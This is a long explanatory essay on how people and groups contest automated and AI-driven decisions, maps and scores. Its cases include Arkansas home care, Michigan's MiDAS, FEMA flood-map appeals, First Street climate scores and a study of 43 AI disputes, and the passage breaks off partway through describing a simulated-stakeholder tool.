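In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm for setting disabled people's hours of home care. The algorithm used about 60 symptoms and other facts about a person to assign them to a category with a fixed number of hours. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Her condition hadn't improved, and nobody could tell her what had changed.

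Someone in her position could appeal, but she would have to show that a formula she couldn't see had treated her wrongly. Legal Aid of Arkansas instead sued on behalf of several people. The litigation uncovered mistakes that no single file would have revealed. The software mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy, and so gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few.

In 2018 a state judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm because the department had not given the public proper notice before making the change. The judge also blocked an emergency rule meant to bring the algorithm back, and the state moved to a different method. The case changed the system for everyone in the programme, including people who had never objected. But the ruling was based on the lack of proper notice, so a department that had followed the procedure might have kept a faulty algorithm.

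### Michigan: most of the accused never got a fair chance to appeal

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud. The system compared their claims with employers' records, and sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter, so that someone who had earned money before losing a job appeared to have earned it while claiming benefits. MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without human involvement. The penalty was up to four times the money in dispute, plus interest.

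People had 30 days to appeal. Many learned of the finding only when the state took their wages or tax refund, long after the deadline. The small number of appeals was therefore a poor measure of how many findings were right.

Michigan stopped using MiDAS alone to determine fraud in 2015, under pressure from a federal lawsuit and from officials in Washington. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings and reversed about 93% of them. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that victims could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay $20 million, about seven years after the automated findings stopped. Individual appeals could clear a person's name, but litigation and the review it helped bring about reached people who had missed the deadline to appeal.

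### Credit files: an added statement that the score ignores

US credit agencies must investigate if a consumer disputes an entry in their file. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of how well this works. Researchers helped 1,001 people review their credit reports, so the results don't depend on who happened to notice a mistake. 262 people found and disputed an error that might matter, and the agencies changed the reports of 206 of them. About one participant in 20 gained more than 25 points on their credit score.

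For a follow-up published in 2015, the FTC went back to 121 people who had at least one dispute that wasn't resolved in their favor. Thirty-seven now accepted that the credit reporting agency was right, and 84 still thought it was wrong. Half of the 84 planned to give up. They may have been mistaken about the entry or tired of disputing it. Agencies usually pass a dispute to the bank or debt collector that supplied the entry, and the entry generally stays if the supplier confirms it. A successful dispute corrects the file but not the matching process that may have put a stranger's debt in it.

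Consumers who lose a dispute can add a short statement giving their side, and the agency must include it, or a summary, in later reports. The statement does not affect the credit score, as FICO, the company behind the most widely used scores, confirms. It might persuade a lender's employee who reads the whole report, but it cannot influence an automated decision based only on the score. Supplementary statements allowed under data protection law could also have no effect if officials attach them to a file and then work from a score.

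### Why a reversal rate isn't an error rate

The Medicare figures do not show that 80% of all refusals were wrong, because the reversal rate covers only the refusals that were appealed. A 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth, *Estate of Lokken*, makes a similar inference. It alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of over 90% because more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On those figures alone, the true error rate could be anything from 0.2% to almost 100%. UnitedHealth denies that it uses the tool to decide coverage.

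Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of them, and reviewers reverse 80. Assume also that the reviewers are always right. Then 80 refusals were certainly wrong and 20 were certainly right. Nobody has looked at the other 900, so between 80 and 980 of the 1,000 were wrong. In general, if N is the number of refusals, A the number appealed and R the number reversed, then the number of errors E satisfies:

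R ≤ E ≤ N − (A − R)

The table applies this to KFF's figures and the inspector general's.

| | Appealed | Reversed, of those appealed | Share of all refusals that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Skilled nursing admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% to 95% |

The programmes have very different reversal rates but nearly the same range of possible error rates, so the figures can't show which one makes the most mistakes.

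Only a check that includes cases nobody appealed can narrow the range of possible error rates. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* describes one such check, in which experts reviewed a random sample of refusals from one week in June 2019. About 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. The Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* puts that at nearly 85,000 wrong refusals a year if the weekly rate held. Insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed refusals in 2019, about six times the error rate in the sample.

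People appealed 7.5% of refusals that year, and reversals amounted to about 6% of all refusals. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, roughly half of the 13% of refusals that were wrong would have stood.

In Michigan, by contrast, the agency's review found an error rate near the top of the possible range. The FTC's study falls in between. Credit reporting agencies changed something for 79% of the people who disputed an entry, but only 21% of all participants had an error that an agency corrected.

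Reviewers aren't always right either, so even these ranges are too precise. As KFF notes, an insurer may reverse a refusal because the doctor has since sent a missing document, in which case the refusal may have been reasonable at the time. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* adds that insurers may reverse refusals because losing before the independent reviewer would hurt their public quality ratings. Some of the refusals that insurers uphold will also be wrong. Reversal rates justify an investigation, particularly when they reach 95%, but they can't show on their own how many refusals were wrong.

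### Do people find a system fairer if they can appeal?

An appeal might also make people more willing to accept a decision they lose. Experiments on this give mixed results.

Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios (2020) tested several kinds of appeal against automated decisions to remove social media posts. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made participants see the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their appeals, participants contested the decision, the use of automation and the idea of moderating content. People cannot raise the last two objections on a form that only covers whether one post broke one rule.

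Yurrita and colleagues (2023) gave 267 people a scenario about an automated loan decision and varied whether the decision came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. They found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. The results may differ from those of the Facebook study because people like the idea of an appeal more than the experience of writing one, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

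When Lyons and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision, most preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part, and a quick answer. They preferred a human partly because they thought one would be more likely to decide in their favour. A later study of 223 people by Yurrita and colleagues (2025) suggests that it also matters who the human is. Of the features they varied, only the decision-maker's profile affected how capable and honest people thought the decision-maker was, and those judgements affected how fair the decision seemed.

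These experiments measured opinions, mostly about hypothetical decisions. None tested whether a better-designed appeal corrects more mistakes, and an institution could make its appeals pleasant, quick and human while still upholding wrong scores.

### Individual appeals, group complaints and audits

Some mistakes can only be found by looking at an individual case. An audit might find that a home-care algorithm is right on average, but only the woman with 25 hours knows that her hands stop working in the evening. She also needs the hours now, and a class action could take years. Abiri cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler showing that people accept even a bad result more readily if the authority gives them reasons they can understand. She may not get any from a lawsuit fought by strangers.

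The case against relying on individual appeals is that they put the work on the people least able to do it. Patients who have just left hospital must meet a deadline to appeal, and those who miss it aren't counted in the figures. Separate appeals also hide what people have in common. Fifty hearing officers could each restore one person's hours of care without anyone noticing that all fifty people have cerebral palsy.

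A group complaint can reveal such a pattern, and an organisation can file one for people too ill or frightened to complain themselves. Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to the authority that supervises AI systems, and the Act also allows collective actions on behalf of consumers. But the authority only has to take complaints into account in its work, so the complainants may gain nothing. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that several countries have not yet appointed all their authorities.

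Audits don't depend on anyone complaining, so Colorado's change to its AI law is a little worrying. The original law would have required annual impact assessments and reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops both requirements but retains duties to disclose information and keep records. People can still request a review of decisions about them. If they do so as often as Medicare Advantage patients appeal, about eight in nine adverse decisions will not be reviewed.

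An agency could add an audit to its appeals fairly cheaply. In the example of 1,000 refusals, it could draw a random 100 from the 900 that nobody appealed and have the same reviewers decide them. If they found ten mistakes, the best estimate would be 90 among the 900, or 170 in total with the 80 already reversed. Allowing for chance, the true total would probably lie between about 130 and 240, a far narrower range than 80 to 980. The agency could then search for cases resembling the ten and reopen them without waiting for an appeal, much as Michigan eventually did with its fraud findings.

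## What does participatory mapping teach about contesting how a place is shown?

A map can misdescribe a whole village, so the people who live there often have to challenge it together. One way is participatory mapping, in which the people who live in or use a place decide what a map records and can then compare it with the official one. Most experience with participatory mapping comes from sketches, satellite images and conventional computer models rather than AI, but some of it goes back decades, so there are outcomes to study.

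### Forest maps in Kalimantan

*Whose Woods Are These?* (Peluso, 1995) introduced the term "counter-mapping" for maps that people make to challenge official ones. The study is about Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, where the state had given much of the forest to logging companies.

In the early 1980s, Indonesian officials sorted forests into six categories by factors such as slope, rainfall and soil erosion, ignoring who already used the land. A later team of planners added satellite images and aerial photographs, which showed the vegetation more accurately. But they grouped the rotating fields of the Dayak, Borneo's indigenous peoples, with scrub and grassland, and considered all of it available for development. They admitted that their maps left out customary boundaries, "although these are essential for detailed planning". The area of forest that companies could turn into farms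 or plantations grew from 16 million hectares on the first maps to 77 million on the second.

Residents of one village in the Kayan Mentarang reserve made their own map with help from the conservation group WWF, forest officials and outside researchers. It showed that the village kept 66% of its land as two protected forests, one to supply wood for village projects and one for widows and orphans to gather from. Only 4% was cultivated. Without checking on the ground, government planners had allocated more than half of the village's land, including all of its fields, to the reserve and a timber company.

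Peluso thought this map carried more weight than a simple sketch because it used the government's own base maps and coordinates. Even so, the minister refused a request to make the reserve a national park, a status that would have allowed some traditional uses. The government did create the park in 1996.

### How residents make a map

The Kayan Mentarang project combined oral histories, sketch maps, GPS and computer mapping, as Sirait, Prasodjo and colleagues (1994) describe in *Mapping Customary Land in East Kalimantan, Indonesia*. Methods vary, but a typical exercise runs like this:

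1. Residents hold a meeting to agree what the map is for and who will take part. Hunters, farmers and people who gather forest products know different places, so a map made only with village leaders will have gaps.
2. They draw the area from memory, using their own names for rivers, ridges, old fields and burial grounds.
3. A smaller group walks the boundaries with a GPS device, ideally with people from neighbouring villages.
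4. A technician combines the GPS points with the sketch and lays the result over the official map.
5. The village and its neighbours check a draft. If they can't agree on a line, they can mark it as disputed or leave it off.
6. The village sends the map to a ministry with a request, or a lawyer submits it to a court, where whoever made it may have to explain under questioning how they did so.

Step 5 is a form of member checking, but it includes the neighbours, who have a reason to look for mistakes.

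In the Malaysian state of Sarawak, a map of this kind helped residents get a serious hearing in court, but it could not make up for thin evidence about the past. Residents of a longhouse called Rumah Nor sued over land that a company had cleared for a pulpwood plantation. In 2001 a High Court judge ruled for them and accepted a map that a man named Samy had surveyed with their help. Fadzilah Majid Cooke quotes the judge's finding that the objections to the survey did not affect its accuracy, and that the residents' ancestors had farmed, fished and hunted in the disputed area. Later that year Sarawak passed a law restricting land surveys to licensed surveyors. In 2005 the Court of Appeal accepted that customary rights can exist without a formal title, but it overturned the judgment because it saw too little evidence that the ancestors had occupied this particular land.

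Residents can also contest official figures by counting themselves. In July 1985, India's Supreme Court ruled that Bombay (now Mumbai) could evict people living in shacks on its pavements, as long as it gave them notice. SPARC, a local organisation, worked with the residents to count about 27,000 of them and published the results as *We, the Invisible*. The mass evictions they feared did not follow, and in 1995 the state made pavement dwellers eligible for rehousing. The new policy came after ten years of campaigning, so it is hard to say how much the count contributed. But a government needs to know who people are to rehouse them, and the residents had shown that they could supply a list.

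### Harm to the people on the map

By the end of 2004, counter-mapping had covered more than a million hectares of Dayak land in West Kalimantan, according to *Counter-mapping and the Dayak lands in West Kalimantan, Indonesia* (2012), from Indonesia's mapping agency, Badan Informasi Geospasial. The movement's supporters later recognised that the maps had created problems.

Peluso had expected mapping to cause some problems. Dayak customs often give people rights to a particular tree or clump of rattan rather than to the ground beneath it. In some fruit forests, almost every tree has a different set of owners. A map with lines around plots can't show this, so mapping tends to turn rights to trees into rights to land, and some people lose out. Mapping also turns a vague border between two villages into a fixed one that they may fight over. Peluso suggests mapping the outer boundary and broad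 types of land use but leaving individual claims off, so that villagers can keep settling those among themselves. She also points out that people can redraw maps, although this is easier for villagers who still have access to mapping technology.

Maps can also put sites at risk, since a map that proves a community uses a cave or a burial ground also shows looters where it is. In *Rights-Based Conservation, REDD+, and Relationality in East Kalimantan, Indonesia*, DePuy (2021) reflects on a counter-mapping project and urges care about which data are public and which are private. Communities can keep two versions of a map and mark sensitive sites only on the one they hold themselves. In some places they may do better with no map, since officials can't easily allocate a forest to someone else if they don't know about it.

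Communities that need technical help come to depend on whoever provides it. In 1995 the equipment was too expensive for most villages, so they relied on outside organisations and on educated members who had often moved to the city. Phones with GPS and free software have since made mapping much cheaper, but somebody still has to turn the data into a document that a court will accept, and that person has much influence over what goes in. Companies rarely have to prove that land is empty, and Tilley (2020), in *The Impulse is Cartographic*, writes that the burden of defending the land remains largely on indigenous and peasant communities.

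### Flood maps: 90 days and an engineer

Americans can contest official flood maps under unusually detailed rules. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) marks areas that it estimates have at least a 1% chance of flooding in any year. Property owners there must buy flood insurance if they have a federally backed mortgage, and they face stricter building rules.

FEMA must announce a proposed change before it takes effect. eCFR's *Appeals from Proposed Flood Elevation Determinations* requires it to publish the new flood heights in the government's official journal, notify the head of the local government and advertise twice in a local newspaper. Owners and leaseholders then have 90 days to appeal. They send their appeals to the local government, which forwards them to FEMA and decides whether to file its own. The procedure is in regular use. In August 2026, WFTV's *Volusia County residents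 have 90 days to appeal new federal flood maps* (2026) reported that the appeal period was open in one Florida county.

Appellants must show that FEMA's figures are scientifically or technically wrong. If they dispute its method, they must provide an alternative analysis and show that it gives more correct results. A registered engineer or surveyor must certify any new data. A resident's memory of where the water stopped in 1985 is useful evidence, but it isn't enough to win an appeal. Other objections, such as a wrong street name, count only as comments, which FEMA handles separately (*Appeal and Comment Processing*, 2023).

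People can share the burden of an appeal. In the Algiers Point neighbourhood of New Orleans, about 70 owners appealed together in 2015, and the city filed a matching appeal, according to GCN (2015). Even so, one owner complained that it was taking all his time. Route Fifty's *Scrambling for High Ground in FEMA Flood Map Disputes* (2015) reports that New York City argued FEMA should take about 26,500 properties out of the flood zone. FEMA agreed in 2016 to redraw the map. Few neighbourhoods could pay for the modelling for such a challenge.

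If a community and FEMA can't settle an appeal by negotiation, the appeal can go to a hearing or an independent scientific panel. FEMA publishes its final decision, sends a copy to everyone who appealed, and must keep all appeals and supporting documents on file. An appellant who still disagrees has 60 days to go to federal court.

Owners who only want to remove their own building from a flood zone can ask for a map amendment at any time. Lee County's *Appeals and Comments*, a Florida guide for property owners, explains that the request is free and takes 30 to 60 days, though owners usually have to pay a surveyor. The political scientist Sarah Pralle told the Associated Press that FEMA approves about 90% of these requests. As with appeals against insurers, the approval rate doesn't measure how much of the map is wrong. A surveyor can tell owners whether they have a case before they apply,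 so weak cases probably drop out early.

Lea and Pralle (2021), in *To Appeal and Amend*, compared preliminary flood maps with the versions in force and found that changes had removed a net total of more than 20,000 buildings from flood zones. Changes were more common where homes were more expensive, buildings were newer and more residents were white. The study shows where maps changed but not who asked for the changes, and newer buildings may simply stand higher. But a survey costs about as much for a cheap house as for an expensive one, so money probably made some difference.

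### Can owners use appeals to hide a real danger?

On 4 July 2025, a flood killed at least 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp on the Guadalupe River in Texas. FEMA had put the camp in its flood zone in 2011. The camp appealed, and FEMA removed 15 buildings from the zone in 2013 and another 15 in 2019 and 2020, as Foley, Keller and Mustian (2025) report in *Camp Mystic appealed to remove buildings from FEMA's 100-year flood map*. The first 15 were at the camp's older site, which the flood devastated.

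This case is the best argument against making maps easy to contest. The camp could afford to challenge the map and had several possible reasons to want its buildings removed from it, such as cheaper insurance or easier construction. The children who slept there had no say in the challenge. By the camp's own calculations, some of the buildings it got removed were within two feet of the flood level.

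The appeals may still have been technically correct. The flood was far worse than the one FEMA's maps are based on, and the head of a Texas floodplain managers' association said that buildings two or three feet higher might have been lost too. But a building can be just above the mapped flood level and still be dangerous. Many people take a flood map to mean that everyone outside the flood zone is safe, according to ABC News' *FEMA flood maps cause 'misunderstanding' among some homeowners, leaving millions without insurance* (2026). Less than 1% of homes in Buncombe County, North Carolina, had federal flood insurance when Hurricane Helene hit in 2024.

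Appeals are still needed, because the maps also contain mistakes that cost people money for no reason. But FEMA's rules let owners and leaseholders appeal if they think a proposal harms their property rights, and most of them will want a lower risk rating. A parent who thinks a cabin is too close to the river has no equivalent right. FEMA could notify the people who use a building before removing it from the zone, and publish how far above the flood level it stands, so that parents could see if the margin was only eight inches.

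### Zillow takes down the scores

First Street, a company that models climate risk, rates homes from 1 to 10 for dangers such as flooding and wildfire. Zillow, the largest US property site, began showing these scores in September 2024. In November 2025 it replaced the scores on more than a million listings with a link to First Street's website, according to *Zillow drops climate risk scores after agents complained of lost sales* (De Chant, 2025). First Street still publishes the scores, and Redfin and Realtor.com were still showing them in December 2025.

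The decisive objection came from the California Regional Multiple Listing Service, which supplies Zillow with listings. Its chief executive, Art Carter, told Inman (*Zillow reverses course and removes climate data from listings*, 2025) that whole neighbourhoods had a predicted 50% chance of flooding that year and a 99% chance within five years, although they had not flooded in 40 or 50 years. Most of the predictions had not changed for almost five years.

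If a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of flooding each year, its chance of staying dry for 40 years would be about one in a trillion. Either the model was badly wrong about these places or something had recently changed there. Residents who say "it has never flooded here" can refute a score that high. They can't refute a modest prediction this way, because a place with a 1% annual risk has about a 67% chance of staying dry for 40 years. Carter did not say how many neighbourhoods had these predictions, so his examples can't show how accurate the scores are overall.

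Some individual owners had made the same complaint and found no way to challenge their ratings, according to SEJ's *Zillow Removes Climate Risk Scores From Home Listings*, which summarises a New York Times report. First Street's *Disputing Property Scores* tells people not to expect a personal response unless the building is new or they have certain FEMA documents, such as a letter amending the flood map. An owner with a surveyor can therefore use a successful FEMA request to reopen a private score. If FEMA was wrong to grant the request, its mistake may carry over into the private score. Owners do occasionally get a score changed. Moneywise describes a New Hampshire man whose flood score fell from 9 to 7 after a reassessment.

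Nebraska sued First Street in August 2026, and Florida followed on 23 October. The Nebraska Attorney General's complaint, *State of Nebraska v. First Street Technology, Inc*, alleges that homeowners have no meaningful way to correct a score and that much of the information behind it is available only to people who pay. The state accepts that any model will make errors, but it objects to First Street presenting uncertain predictions as facts.

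There is good reason to doubt scores for single addresses. Claims Journal's *Florida Sues Climate Modeler First Street Over Home Risk Scores* (2026) reports that when Bloomberg compared First Street's flood estimates for Los Angeles with an academic team's, the two overlapped only a quarter of the time. Scientific models can disagree this way without anyone being dishonest, and the law professor Madison Condon warns in the same article that lawsuits like Florida's could discourage companies from publishing risk data at all.

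Zillow removed accurate scores along with wrong ones, which left buyers with less information. Owners with wrong scores got no correction, since anyone who follows the link will find the same number. Agents had complained that the scores hurt sales, but an accurate warning does that too. The objection worked because the people making it controlled something Zillow needed, and nobody had to establish which homes First Street had scored wrongly.

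### When a coffee farm looks like a forest

The EU's deforestation law will ban the sale of coffee, cocoa, rubber and several other products if they come from land deforested after 2020. Companies must collect the coordinates of the plots where their goods were grown. To help them check, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published a world map of forest cover in 2020, based largely on satellite data.

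The law defines forest as more than half a hectare of land with trees over five metres tall covering more than 10% of the ground. It excludes land used mainly for farming, even if the crops grow under trees. Satellites detect the trees far more easily than the coffee bushes in their shade, so the map can show a smallholder's coffee farm as forest. When a buyer enters the farm's coordinates, its software may find coffee where the map shows forest and flag the plot as deforested, although the farmer has cut nothing down. Thirty years ago, Peluso described planners making the same mistake when they assumed that forests villagers had planted and tended were natural.

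The Commission stresses that its map isn't legally binding and that companies can rely on other evidence. A farmer could show her buyer dated photographs, older satellite images or a boundary map made by her cooperative. Users can also send comments to the research centre, which has issued revised versions of the map. But no one has to answer the farmer by a set deadline, and she has no right to have the map of her plot changed.

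The law's formal complaints procedure doesn't help smallholders much, because it is for reporting companies that may have broken the rules. People with a sufficient interest can ask a court to review an authority's decision, but a buyer who stops buying from a farm hasn't made an official decision. A buyer with thousands of plots to check may find it cheaper to drop a flagged farm than to investigate it. Smallholders would be much better off if buyers had to tell them about a flag and give them time to respond.

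In December 2025 the EU postponed the law for the second time, to 30 December 2026 for large and medium-sized companies and 30 June 2027 for most smaller ones. Cooperatives that map their members' farms before then will have maps to show when the first farms are flagged.

### From maps to written summaries

The wheelchair users whose need for ramps disappeared from the council's summary could make the equivalent of a counter-map. They could visit every stop on the replacement route, photograph the kerbs and list the stops they can't use. If the council published the replies with names removed, they could also write their own summary and cite each reply about ramps. Councillors could then compare the two accounts and see that the council's summary had left out the need for ramps.

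A counter-summary can distort things too. "Wheelchair users want ramps" might become the group's official position even if some members would prefer a door-to-door service, much as a map fixes a boundary that used to be flexible. A list of who needs which stop would also reveal where disabled people live. The group could follow the Kalimantan advice and publish the need without details about individuals.

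The council could borrow FEMA's timetable by publishing the summary as a draft, announcing a fixed period for objections and voting only after answering them. Ninety days may be too long for a bus route, but three weeks would probably be enough. The standard of evidence should be much lower than FEMA's. Someone who objects that 40 replies mention ramps should only have to point to those replies, not hire an engineer.

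The council should also keep a dated public record of each objection, its answer and any change to the text. The transport department could then see that the version it used in March had eight points and that the council added a ninth in April. The record would also help with the problem at Camp Mystic. If a landlords' association persuaded a council to delete tenants' complaints about damp from a housing summary, the tenants could find out who asked for the change and on what evidence, and then object.

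## What can groups do when there is no channel for objections?

The 40 wheelchair users can object to a draft summary only if the council publishes one. Groups without such a procedure go to courts, regulators, unions and newspapers. These routes are slow and often expensive, but groups have used them to force institutions to abandon some AI systems.

### How 43 disputes unfolded

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* is the broadest comparison of such disputes. It covers 43 cases in which identifiable people made specific demands of whoever built, used or governed an AI system. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and added cases from two earlier studies and from the news, which gave them 87 candidates. They excluded manifestos, academic critiques and general online discussion because these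 contained no demands of anyone in particular, and they stopped collecting cases when further ones added no new insights.

One researcher coded every case and wrote a timeline for it, and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 cases, mainly because the checker had found more sources, and settled these by discussion.

The challengers were affected individuals, public-interest groups, workers' and professional organisations, and regulators. Regulators belong on this list because they sometimes can't enforce their own orders. Affected individuals acted alone in only two cases. A customer sued McDonald's over voice recordings at a drive-through and got nothing, and an Air Canada passenger won compensation after the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about a fare.

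People contested a system's outputs, its design, the purpose it was used for, the institution's practices (such as secrecy), and physical infrastructure such as data centres. Many disputes began with an output and then extended to other targets. In Idaho, disabled people who objected to cuts in their Medicaid support went on to challenge the formula behind the cuts and the state's refusal to disclose it.

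Institutions responded in six ways, often using several in the same dispute:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. |
| Deny or play down the harm | An executive at a US eating disorders charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot. |
| Restrict who can object, or where | Arkansas argued that people had to exhaust their individual appeals before going to court. |
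| Defend the system | Boris Johnson, then UK prime minister, called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" and "dependable". |
| Withhold information | Idaho claimed that its formula was a trade secret. |
| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon appealed a €32 million French fine for monitoring warehouse workers, and carried on monitoring them. |

### Which disputes changed something?

According to the study, 30 of the 43 disputes changed something. Institutions abandoned or repaired the system in 21 cases, and 15 cases led to wider reforms. Only seven got people compensation or restored what they had lost. Some disputes were about harm that hadn't happened yet, so there was nobody to compensate. But a group can also win a reform that does nothing for the people already harmed.

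These figures are not a success rate. The researchers drew on news coverage, court cases, and earlier research into AI harms and decisions to discontinue algorithms, so the sample probably contains too many systems that institutions abandoned. A group that complained, got no reply and never reached a journalist couldn't appear in it. The coding also has some inconsistencies. For example, the table records compensation in a wage dispute at McDonald's, but proceedings were still ongoing according to the case description. None of the 43 cases is about a summary of what people said, and the closest are disputes over scores.

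The study is more useful for comparing cases. The researchers identified five factors that affected the outcome:

- whether people could show a concrete harm and trace it to somebody
- whether they formed a visible coalition
- whether change was cheap for the institution and it had an alternative
- whether anyone could enforce a decision
- how the challengers framed the problem

They argue that strength in one of these can't make up for weakness in another. Four disputes with obvious harm, a clear culprit, public pressure and a cheap alternative all ended within a year. In one, an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades in the UK in 2020, and the government went back to teachers' grades within days. The wheelchair users' dispute has most of these features, since the council wrote the summary and could add a sentence about ramps for almost nothing.

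Two other cases both involved well-documented harm and organised opponents, but their outcomes differed because of enforcement. The AI company Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, because a US court could award the authors damages under copyright law. European authorities fined the US facial recognition company Clearview AI €95.7 million, but the company has largely avoided paying and argues that it is outside their jurisdiction.

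How groups framed their objections mattered most when the institution kept its system secret. After Idaho called its formula a trade secret, the people suing argued that the state had given them no meaningful chance to challenge the cuts, an argument they could make without seeing the formula. Houston teachers made much the same argument when their school district rated them with a proprietary algorithm. In 2017 the district agreed not to fire teachers over scores they couldn't challenge.

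A legal win can also take years to have any effect. The Idaho lawsuit began in 2012, and a 2017 settlement required the state to replace the tool and improve appeals. In March 2025 a court held the department in contempt for its delays and appointed someone to supervise it. The state still hadn't finished in 2026.

The study doesn't count how many wins were partial or later reversed, but its table marks 7 of the 30 successful disputes as ongoing. The number of incomplete wins is higher than that. San Francisco, for instance, banned city agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, and the table treats that dispute as finished. But in 2024, a lawsuit alleged that the police had evaded the ban, and voters let the police adopt surveillance tools first and seek approval up to a year later. The researchers therefore advise groups to plan, before they win, for a separate stage of making sure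 the promised change happens.

### Wellington's 330 surplus staff

In August 2025 Matt Prosser, chief executive of Wellington City Council in New Zealand, asked the consultancy Deloitte to review the council's processes and spending. In its report, which cost NZ$435,000, Deloitte claimed that the council had 330 more staff than it needed. When Prosser released the report that November, he called it "a diagnostic snapshot" that the council still had to test, according to Inside Government's *Wellington City Council releases Deloitte report* (2025). RNZ (2025) reported that he also thought some recommendations went against the community's wishes.

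The council workers' union, the Public Service Association, objected the same day. PSA (2025) called the comparison with other councils crude because Wellington provides services that many of them don't, such as social housing. The union also pointed out a warning in the report's fine print against relying on its assumptions to make decisions.

More basic mistakes emerged later, Wong (2026) reported in *Mayor* for New Zealand's publicly funded local journalism service. Deloitte had double-counted current employees with vacant roles and used three-year-old figures from the Taxpayers' Union, a lobby group. A paper for a council meeting in late August 2026 added that Deloitte had costed part-time staff at full-time salaries and assumed that any role with "project" in its title was a duplicate. Deloitte had overstated staff costs by $21.5 million. The paper gave 284 as a more accurate number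 than 330, but did not correct for other possible errors.

A few days later the mayor, Andrew Little, said on the radio that "large chunks" of the report were "written by AI". He didn't say which parts, or how he knew. An earlier statement from Deloitte neither confirms nor rules out his claim. The firm said that it uses AI tools where appropriate, that a human must sign off all analysis and conclusions, and that it was satisfied with this report's conclusions.

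The evidence that the report was wrong is therefore much stronger than the evidence that AI wrote it. This hardly matters for the staff, who would need the same correction whether a consultant or a language model had counted someone twice.

The council could challenge the report because it had paid for it and held the staffing records. An employee whose job looked like a duplicate because of its title was in a much weaker position. New Zealand's Employment Relations Act requires employers who propose to cut jobs to give affected staff relevant information and a chance to comment before deciding. That right is valuable, but it applies to the council's proposal and not to Deloitte's report. Data protection rights don't help much either, because "330 excess staff" isn't personal data about anyone.

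Staff did have a proposal to comment on in 2026. In July, the council planned to abolish 144 roles and create 80, a net loss of 64, according to PSA's *Major Wellington City Council restructure is wrong time for upheaval* (2026). In September, it settled on abolishing 141 and creating 94, a net loss of 47, according to PSA's *Wellington City Council job cuts a short-sighted hit to the capital* (2026). Staff comments may have saved some jobs, but PSA doesn't credit them in either statement. The union says the council blamed its budget for the cuts, so it isn't clear that Deloitte's number had much to do with them.

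### Asking for no synthesis at all

Some people don't want a better synthesis. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported on two AI characters from the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research. Amina was a fictional woman who had fled Sudan and lived in a refugee camp in Chad, and Abdalla was a fictional soldier in one of the forces fighting in Sudan. A class taught by Eduardo Albrecht, a senior fellow at the centre, made them so people could learn about the conflict by talking to them. A paper about the project suggested that such characters could also help make a case to donors quickly.

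Many people who tried the characters at a workshop reacted badly and said that refugees are perfectly capable of speaking for themselves. Albrecht told 404 Media that the class had only been playing with the concept and was not proposing that the UN adopt it. The project's paper recorded the objections, but nobody had to answer them. A woman living in a camp in Chad also had no obvious way to find out that Amina existed.

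One way to tell this kind of objection from a demand for correction is to ask whether an accurate version would satisfy the person objecting. The wheelchair users would be satisfied if the summary included ramps. But a more accurate Amina would probably worsen the problem her critics object to, because the more convincing she is, the easier it is to leave out real refugees.

Institutions can mistake a demand to stop using a system for a demand to correct it. Amsterdam's advisory council told the city to stop Smart Check, and the city responded by improving it. The legal opinion behind Open Rights Group's asylum campaign is closer to a demand for correction, since it accepts that AI may help with claims if the safeguards are good enough.

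Refusals sometimes succeed. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* describes how a New Zealand minister halted a plan to predict which children were at risk of harm, and how a town in Missouri changed its land-use rules to keep out a data centre. In both cases, an elected official or body could end the project.

Refusals achieved much less against facial recognition in São Paulo's metro and against Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government, which prevents Google from withdrawing its services. In both cases, most of the harms had not yet happened, and the demands threatened something the institution badly wanted. The researchers suggest that groups in such cases first gather evidence, for instance through coordinated freedom of information requests, and push for procedural safeguards.

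Refusing a synthesis can also leave a group worse off. If residents persuade the council not to use AI, its officers might read only a sample of the 400 replies and still miss the ones about the ramps. The case for refusal is stronger when the people portrayed are available and willing to speak than when the realistic alternative is that nobody hears from them at all.

### What simulated people are good for

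The best case for characters like Amina is that a meeting may otherwise never consider the people who aren't there. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tested this idea at a student assembly about making a university campus more sustainable. Their tool, which used GPT-4o, worked like this:

1. It transcribed the students' discussion as they talked.
2. It invented three people whom the decisions might affect but who weren't in the room, each with a short biography.
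3. The students chose one, and the tool wrote what that person would dispute and what they would find missing.
4. It could also suggest a question from that person for a panel of experts.

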